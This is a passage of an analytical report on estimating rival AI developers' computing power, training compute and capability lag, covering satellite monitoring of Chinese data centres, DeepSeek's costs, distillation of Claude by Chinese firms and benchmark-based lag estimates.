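| June 2025 | Coloured smears from moving fans on Building 1 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, and a crane still over Building 4 | 19,000 |
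| May 2026 | Moving fans on Building 4, and cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Moving fans on Building 5 | 81,000 |

Epoch also predicts when the next buildings will open, using the same calculation as the CIA's bomb analysts. The local government announced a completion filing for Building 2 in September 2026, and Epoch added three months for installing the servers. A rival's own record is a better basis for such dates than American experience. For Building 6, Epoch used the time Huawei had taken over earlier buildings there and at another campus, and estimated that it will open in February 2028.

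Horinger has about 18 percent of the power supply of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the AI data centre with the most computing power in the world, but only 7 percent of its computing power. Horinger's Huawei chips do less work per watt than American chips, so an analyst who estimated from electricity alone and assumed American chips would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about 2.5.

Images also rarely show who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger complex in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch names the technology company ByteDance as the chips' owner and user, but marks each entry "speculative". Images of running fans don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

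Small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A developer with inefficient chips is easier to find because it needs more power for the same amount of computing. A 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 if they were only as efficient as those at Horinger.

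Electricity records could help outsiders identify a rival's data centres, which draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so an analyst could mistake one of them for a data centre. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The analyst would also need the local power company's records, which a rival government is unlikely to hand over.

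### What developers disclose

Developers themselves used to be one of the best sources. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading American developers have also become much more secretive about such details.

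Chinese developers have generally disclosed more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that DeepSeek had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to running all the chips continuously for 57 days. That total covers the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Chinese developers don't release everything, however. In September 2025 Alibaba offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services, although it had let anyone download many smaller ones.

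An open-weight model is the best evidence a developer can give, but outsiders can't tell from the weights how many experiments failed, and usually can't tell what data the model was trained on. A released model, like a successful missile test, shows the minimum its developer can do.

A developer may already have a much better model than any it has released. On 24 November 2026, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. When companies hold models back, a comparison of public models partly measures how willing each company is to release them. If an American company waits a year to release a model and a Chinese company releases its own at once, the Chinese company will look closer to the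 American one than it is.

Outsiders can learn something about a rival's resources from company accounts, but little about its technical results. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This suggests they have less income of their own to spend on chips, but a wealthy parent company or the state could make up the difference.

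Recruitment can show what a company wants to do next. A developer that starts hiring chip designers probably wants to design its own chips. Job advertisements do not show whether the new hires succeed, and a company that uses AI to do more of its research may make progress without advertising any jobs.

Outsiders sometimes learn more from leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing resources and Huawei's hardware. It checks his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, which is sensible because executives may exaggerate even in private. Bloomberg's sources have also described a DeepSeek data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip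 order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Satellite images should eventually show whether a site of that size is being built, but they may not reveal who owns it.

### Why AI research leaves fewer traces than a missile

AI developers don't have to do anything as visible as a missile test flight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

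Scher cites a study of the ideas behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed around half of these ideas with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. Even the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 used a cluster that would draw only about 2 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

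The number of researchers who matter to frontier AI is also small. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, so analysts could in principle follow who works where. But as AI systems take over more of the research, analysts will have fewer people to follow, and a copy of an AI system is much harder to notice than a scientist who changes jobs.

Small experiments don't usually show which ideas are good, however. Engineers report that many ideas that work well at small scale fail in larger models, and Scher notes that several of the most important advances bring different benefits at different scales. A developer therefore needs many more chips to find out. Outsiders will probably miss the discovery, but they have a better chance of seeing the building where the developer uses it.

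*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only three companies make the fast memory that the best chips need, and one makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Tracking will get harder as China makes more of its own chips. A state could also hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

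### Can states see enough to deter each other?

How much rivals can see of each other's AI projects matters for deterrence as well as forecasting. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce overwhelming superiority. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and could escalate to cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage each side from seeking overwhelming superiority.

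The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not see enough for deterrence to work. They can watch chips and data centres most easily, but a rival could improve its algorithms a great deal without buying more of either. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary project for one and attack it.

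A hypothetical example shows how serious the second mistake could be. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to a decisive breakthrough in any year. The other side's intelligence services would detect this 70 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival was not close. About 27 percent of alarms would then be correct, so if every alarm led to an attack, almost three in four attacks would hit a project that posed no immediate danger.

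Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. On the problem of visibility, supporters of deterrence can reply that an alarm that is right a quarter of the time is a good reason to look more closely, though a poor one for bombing a data centre, and that the proposal starts with espionage. A state also doesn't need to detect every clever idea if its rival must build something large to exploit it. Spies can also learn things that satellites can't, as Soviet spies did about the American bomb.

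Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list national intelligence among six ways to check on large AI projects. They think countries could use it without the other side's help, but they call its effectiveness unclear and treat satellite images only as a supplement. They are more hopeful about combining intelligence with interviews, whistleblowers and devices that monitor the chips, but much of that technology does not exist yet and a rival would have to allow its use. Scher and Thiergart likewise think countries could probably verify many agreements if the countries being monitored cooperate to some extent.

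Arnold's objection is strongest against a threat to strike when a rival is about to succeed, because the state making the threat would need to know what is happening inside the rival's computers. States could more easily enforce a limit on the size of data centres, since they can see large ones. But companies also build large data centres to serve ordinary customers, so a limit low enough to stop a dangerous project would probably also stop a lot of normal business.

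### How governments track rivals

Scher notes that arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own means of surveillance and forbade interference. China and the United States have no such agreement about AI.

American agencies collect secret information about Chinese AI, but outsiders can't judge how good it is. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing power. It argues that officials can't know how China uses that power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Such a rule would help most with the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are left out of counts of the chips they own. Private firms also track data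 centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' article *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a model that uses satellite images, but sells it rather than publishing it.

CSET proposed its watch on Chinese research in 2022 and has since studied whether AI chips could report their location. Tavenner (2026) introduces that study in *Should We Track AI Chips?* In one version, servers in known places send a chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timings from several servers could show roughly which country the chip is in. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) had proposed the broader idea of using mechanisms on chips to manage national security risks.

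Location checks would probably help most with smuggling, where published estimates differ by hundreds of thousands of chips. They would not help count Huawei's chips, and even reliable location data would not show what a chip's owner is training.

American policy will also affect how much outsiders can see. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over export controls and enforcing them much more strictly. If the United States sold China more chips, it would have a better record of how many China owned, but China would have more computing power. Stricter enforcement would probably keep China's stock smaller but leave analysts to guess at more of it.

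## How well do money and computing power predict what an AI model can do?

Even an exact count of a developer's chips wouldn't show how good its models are. The developer may use most of the chips to serve customers, or it may have learned to train a better model with fewer of them. An analyst who starts from money or chips has to work through several steps:

budget → chips → training compute → capability

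Analysts can try to calculate a model's training compute. Predicting its capability from that figure is harder, because developers differ in skill and all of them keep improving.

### From a budget to a training run

An analyst can estimate how much computing power a budget buys by dividing it by the price of a chip or chip-hour. Developers rarely publish these prices, and reasonable estimates differ. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An outside analysis, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), used the equivalent of about $1.16. A budget of $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours at $2, or 86 million at $1.16.

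The next step is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually reaches. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is:

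10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The chip's speed is on its specification sheet, but outsiders usually have to guess the other three numbers. The table shows what happens if each guess could be off by a factor of two.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Days | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

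The total can be too high or too low by a factor of eight. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, as in the laboratory budget, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.3. The high case is less likely than the low one because 80 percent utilisation would be extraordinarily good.

For an open-weight model, analysts can check the total without knowing anything about the chips. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it reads, where a token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

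6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, which is typical, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process about twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit speed, utilisation was about 17 percent. An analyst who assumed 40 percent of that speed would have overestimated the training compute by more than a factor of two.

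*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used different formulas and reached a similar result, predicting about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the whole run. These checks make it unlikely that DeepSeek greatly understated the run, but they don't rule it out, because outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens, although anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters.

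### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, but it estimated that its final training run would have cost $5.576 million if it had rented the chips, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. Neither the chip-hours nor the dollar figure included earlier research and experiments. The estimate drew wide attention in January 2025. CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) describes investors focusing on "$6 million", a fraction of what DeepSeek's rivals had spent.

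In *DeepSeek Debates*, SemiAnalysis called DeepSeek's training cost "a very narrow portion of the total cost" and was confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. OODA Loop's summary of the analysis, also titled *DeepSeek Debates*, gives figures of about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, and about $1.3 billion for servers in total. Wccftech gives the total as $1.6 billion.

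The published cost and the hardware estimates could both be right, because they measure different things. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, they could supply 438 million chip-hours a year, of which the final run used 2.8 million, or about 0.6 percent. The rest would have been available for experiments, other models and customers. But according to Wccftech, DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which also used them for trading.

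DeepSeek has not published the cost of its experiments, but the Allen Institute for AI has described some of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on its open model, explains that the developers tried four settings at the same time for one stage of training. Each trial ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 chip-hours, and the developers needed only the best result. The report gives the training time instead of a price, but that time mostly reflects running a method the developers had already worked out.

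An analyst who took $5.6 million as the total cost of building a company like DeepSeek would have underestimated it by a factor of 100 or more. But an analyst who knew about all the hardware could also have made a large error, by assuming that DeepSeek used all 50,000 chips for 90 days to train one model, at 40 percent utilisation. That would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 50 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The error would come from misjudging how DeepSeek divided its chips among jobs, which an accurate chip count would not reveal.

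### Getting more from the same computing

DeepSeek's result was impressive even after these corrections. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's training run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had released five months earlier, in July 2024. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, on better chips, and its model performed about as well as DeepSeek's or worse. DeepSeek had greater algorithmic efficiency, which means it got more capability from a given amount of training compute. Much of this efficiency came from a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token.

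Developers have long been improving algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, chips would have become 11 times better over the same period. The two gains multiply, so the same budget could have gone almost 500 times as far.

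Language models are harder to compare over time, because a test that is difficult for one generation is often trivial for the next. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, so they could compare two models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

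capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains from using more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The estimate uses three such families, and *k* averaged 0.168 across them. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

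If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, an eightfold error in training compute equals about 14 months of progress (ln 8 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.16 years). But the sixfold rate is very uncertain. All three model families came from Meta, with only four models in each, and the estimates from them differed considerably.

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency | An eightfold error equals |
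|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 15 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 18 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 8 months |
| Average | 0.168 | 6× | 14 months |

After allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve by a factor of 1 to 50 each year. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V3.

The 14-month figure applies to a developer whose compute stays the same. The best models were improving faster, by 0.55 units a year, because their developers were also using more compute. At that pace, an eightfold difference in compute, which corresponds to about 0.35 units (0.168 × ln 8), equals nearly eight months of progress. Even so, an outsider with a typical compute estimate could not have ranked the ten best models at the time, which included ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, because they were all within about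 0.2 units of one another.

Individual developers can also differ widely from the average. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, it should roughly double in five months, much less than the elevenfold difference between DeepSeek and Meta. Either DeepSeek was unusually efficient or Meta was unusually inefficient. An analyst who mirror-imaged in 2024, assuming that a Chinese developer needed as many chip-hours as Meta, would have expected DeepSeek-V3 much later than it arrived.

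A rival with fewer chips may also gain less from a new method, because many improvements help larger training runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If most improvements are like this, a developer can copy a method from a richer rival's paper and still gain less from it than the rival does.

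### Claude needed less than outsiders thought

Outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the models under that limit advanced the frontier.

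backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and not just the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶, because the statement covers only "most" of them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the computing power of about 50,000 H100s, and now halved that to about 25,000. To keep the estimate consistent with Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov also had to change assumptions about the model's size and how efficiently the chips run. Many outside estimates have this weakness. They are chains of guesses that fit together, and a different chain might have fitted just as well.

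Anthropic's spending shows how an outsider might overestimate the cost of a single run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 an hour, the chips would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of Anthropic's spending that quarter. An analyst who assumed that even a tenth of the money went into one such run would have overestimated its cost about sevenfold.

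Outsiders can't verify Kaplan's statement, because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. The statement benefits Anthropic by making its researchers look efficient, but it also has disadvantages for the company, which make it more believable. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for regulation. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that such a threshold could miss some highly capable models and that regulators should lower it to 10²⁵. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Even the lower threshold would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

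The disclosure makes chip counts less reassuring to anyone hoping a chip shortage will hold China back. Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, enough in theory for two simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer would still need Anthropic's methods to get the same result. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he can't see their data. A rival with the same compute therefore might not be able to build an equally good model.

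Kaplan also published figures for pretraining loss, a measurement closer to capability than training compute is. It records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the developer trains it further by rewarding good answers, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI had released its own figures in November, for 13 models going back to 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. An outsider who extended the earlier trend would have missed this change.

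OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of text. Loss also does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write useful programs. Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model if its developer releases the version from before that training, as DeepSeek did with V3, but for closed models they rely on the developer to report it.

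### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can also improve a model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model. This is often legitimate, as when DeepSeek improved V3 using outputs from its own R1 series, which is good at step-by-step reasoning. But a developer can also distil a competitor's model without permission. The developer's own training compute then leaves out part of the work behind the result, because that part was done on the competitor's chips.

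OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic gave much more detail a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to obtain |
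|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records. It says the records led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is fairly strong evidence of deliberate copying, because ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch in such a coordinated way. However, Anthropic hasn't published the records for others to check.

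DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1, published in September 2025, that the model had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train it probably contained some text written by other companies' AI. Distillation can therefore happen by accident, so if a model sometimes sounds like a competitor's, that is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign.

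It is hard to tell how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the text it used to train V3. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. The later stages of training, where such data would be most useful, took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. A few thousand very good worked examples might improve a model more than billions of ordinary web pages.

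Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls. It argues that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. This may be true of MiniMax and mostly wrong about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own papers describe the efficient design that made V3 cheap to train, and the company could not have obtained that design by asking Claude questions.

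Distillation makes it harder to infer a developer's resources from its model's test scores, or to predict the model's abilities from the developer's chip count. Estimates based on test scores will overstate the developer's compute or the quality of its methods. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason, but they could exclude only the ones they knew about. Predictions based on chip counts will understate what the model can do, probably most of all in the skills that distillers seek most. The campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, so a model could do very well on tests of those skills and be weaker at everything else.

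A developer that relies on distillation also needs a better model to copy, so distillation is a good way to catch up but not to take the lead. The developer's progress could slow if the better model's owner cut off access or stopped releasing its best work.

### What computing power still limits

Training compute is better evidence of what a developer can't do than of what it can. With the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly four years at 40 percent utilisation, so a developer with no other chips has certainly not completed one. But this limits only the number of operations. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, after two years a developer can match the result of a 10²⁶ run with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3 took.

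Developers also need chips to find out which new methods work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress depends on both labour and the compute available for research:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a developer with the same staff as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's speed. To match the rival by adding staff alone, it would need between six and seven times as much labour. The exponents are an assumption, and they may overstate how fast the developer with fewer chips would progress. As AI systems do more of the research, chips supply labour as well as compute, and a developer with a tenth of both would progress at a tenth of the speed.

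Tadepalli applies the formula to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, outsiders could anticipate part of such an acceleration from the company's purchases. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

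Serving customers also takes chips. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. If 10,000 chips ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could give about a million people 50 tokens a second each. But chips that serve users often wait for data from memory, and at 5 percent utilisation the same chips would serve only about 135,000 people. Raw chip speed is therefore a rough guide to how many users a developer can support. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that new chips can be much better at serving models than their raw speed suggests, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure this.

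Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so it matters how a developer divides them. DeepSeek's founder said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on advanced chips instead. Outsiders can seldom see how a company divides its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee its work. If Chinese developers published their compute allocations, analysts would no longer have to guess at the figure that would have misled them most about DeepSeek.

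Spending gives a rough idea of how many of these jobs a developer can do at once. Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026. By You's estimate, it has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends in about two weeks what SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent on all its servers by early 2025. The difference allows Anthropic to make many more attempts, even if very little of it goes into making any one training run larger.

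Extra attempts can help a great deal when nobody knows which idea will work. Suppose each large attempt at a new kind of model has an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding. A developer that can afford one attempt will probably fail, while one that can afford five has an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The poorer developer might still succeed first. An analyst who knew both budgets would be right to think the richer developer more likely to succeed, but could not tell from the budgets alone how good either developer's next model would be.

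## How far behind is a rival AI developer, and when will it catch up?

Once a rival AI developer releases a model, outsiders can test it and measure the lag, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. Analysts pick a score on a test, find the date when each side first reached it, and subtract:

lag = date the rival reached the score − date the leader reached it

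Estimates of how far behind a rival is are seldom exact, because two models rarely get the same score. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024, and o1 had scored 143 that December. R1 was therefore one to four months behind, depending on which OpenAI model an analyst compares it with.

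Epoch repeats the comparison for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

A lag measured this way grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops suddenly when one is released. An estimate made the week before a major release can be months longer than one made the week after, even though the developer had nearly finished the model by the first estimate.

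### Recent estimates

Epoch has also compared open-weight models with the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 study. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough measure of China's lag too.

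The open models were also 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI had found that the best models were gaining 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both results can be right if the best models improved unusually fast in early 2026. But converting points into months requires choosing a pace, and here the choice nearly doubles the estimated lag.

The US government tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. It gave V4 nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Ho and colleagues, it assumed that a model's success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the task:

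chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, giving each field equal weight. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, gives the smallest figure. It put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives a figure of 6 percent for June and mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. Neither report explains how Bloomberg Intelligence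 calculates the percentage.

The same gap in performance can mean a lag of weeks or of a year, depending on how fast the leader has been improving. Suppose the best American score on a test is 80 out of 100 and the best Chinese score is 3 percent lower, at 77.6. If the American score rose steadily by 40 points over the past year, it passed 77.6 about three weeks ago. If it rose by only 2.4 points, it passed 77.6 a year ago.

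Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said at Harvard on 5 October 2026 that the American lead was "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead largely to America's access to advanced chips, though he said that smuggling and remote access partly make up for China's small chip output. Sullivan knows how governments judge such things, but he left office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so any secret intelligence he saw in the job is older than the models he was comparing.

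### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look much better than CAISI's did. They put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to crypto.news. Six of CAISI's nine tests show where the disagreement comes from. Two of them used tasks that are not public, so developers could not easily train on them.

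| Test | Held out? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | No | 92% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | No | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | No | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | No | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Yes | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Yes | 63% | 46% |

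V4 matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on three well-known public tests but was far behind on both held-out ones. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned the model to popular tests. But V4 also did badly on hacking challenges from a public website, so part of the shortfall is probably a real weakness at certain kinds of work.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad, but its estimate of the lag still depends on how it weighted them. Hacking and abstract reasoning each counted for a fifth of the total but had only one test each, and V4 did poorly on both. Giving most of the weight to mathematics and science would have produced a much shorter lag from the same results.

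The choice of test mattered even more for Kimi K3, a very large model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated its lag on two popular indexes.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Compared with the American trend line | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

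Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives 58 percent of its index to agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps) and short programming problems. K3 is very good at both. Epoch's index accounts for each test's difficulty, and its early results for K3 included hard mathematics, where K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Epoch figures are preliminary because scaling01 calculated K3's score from the few results available in the first days.

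Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests that it chose itself. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5, on 12. Two thirds of the tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking.

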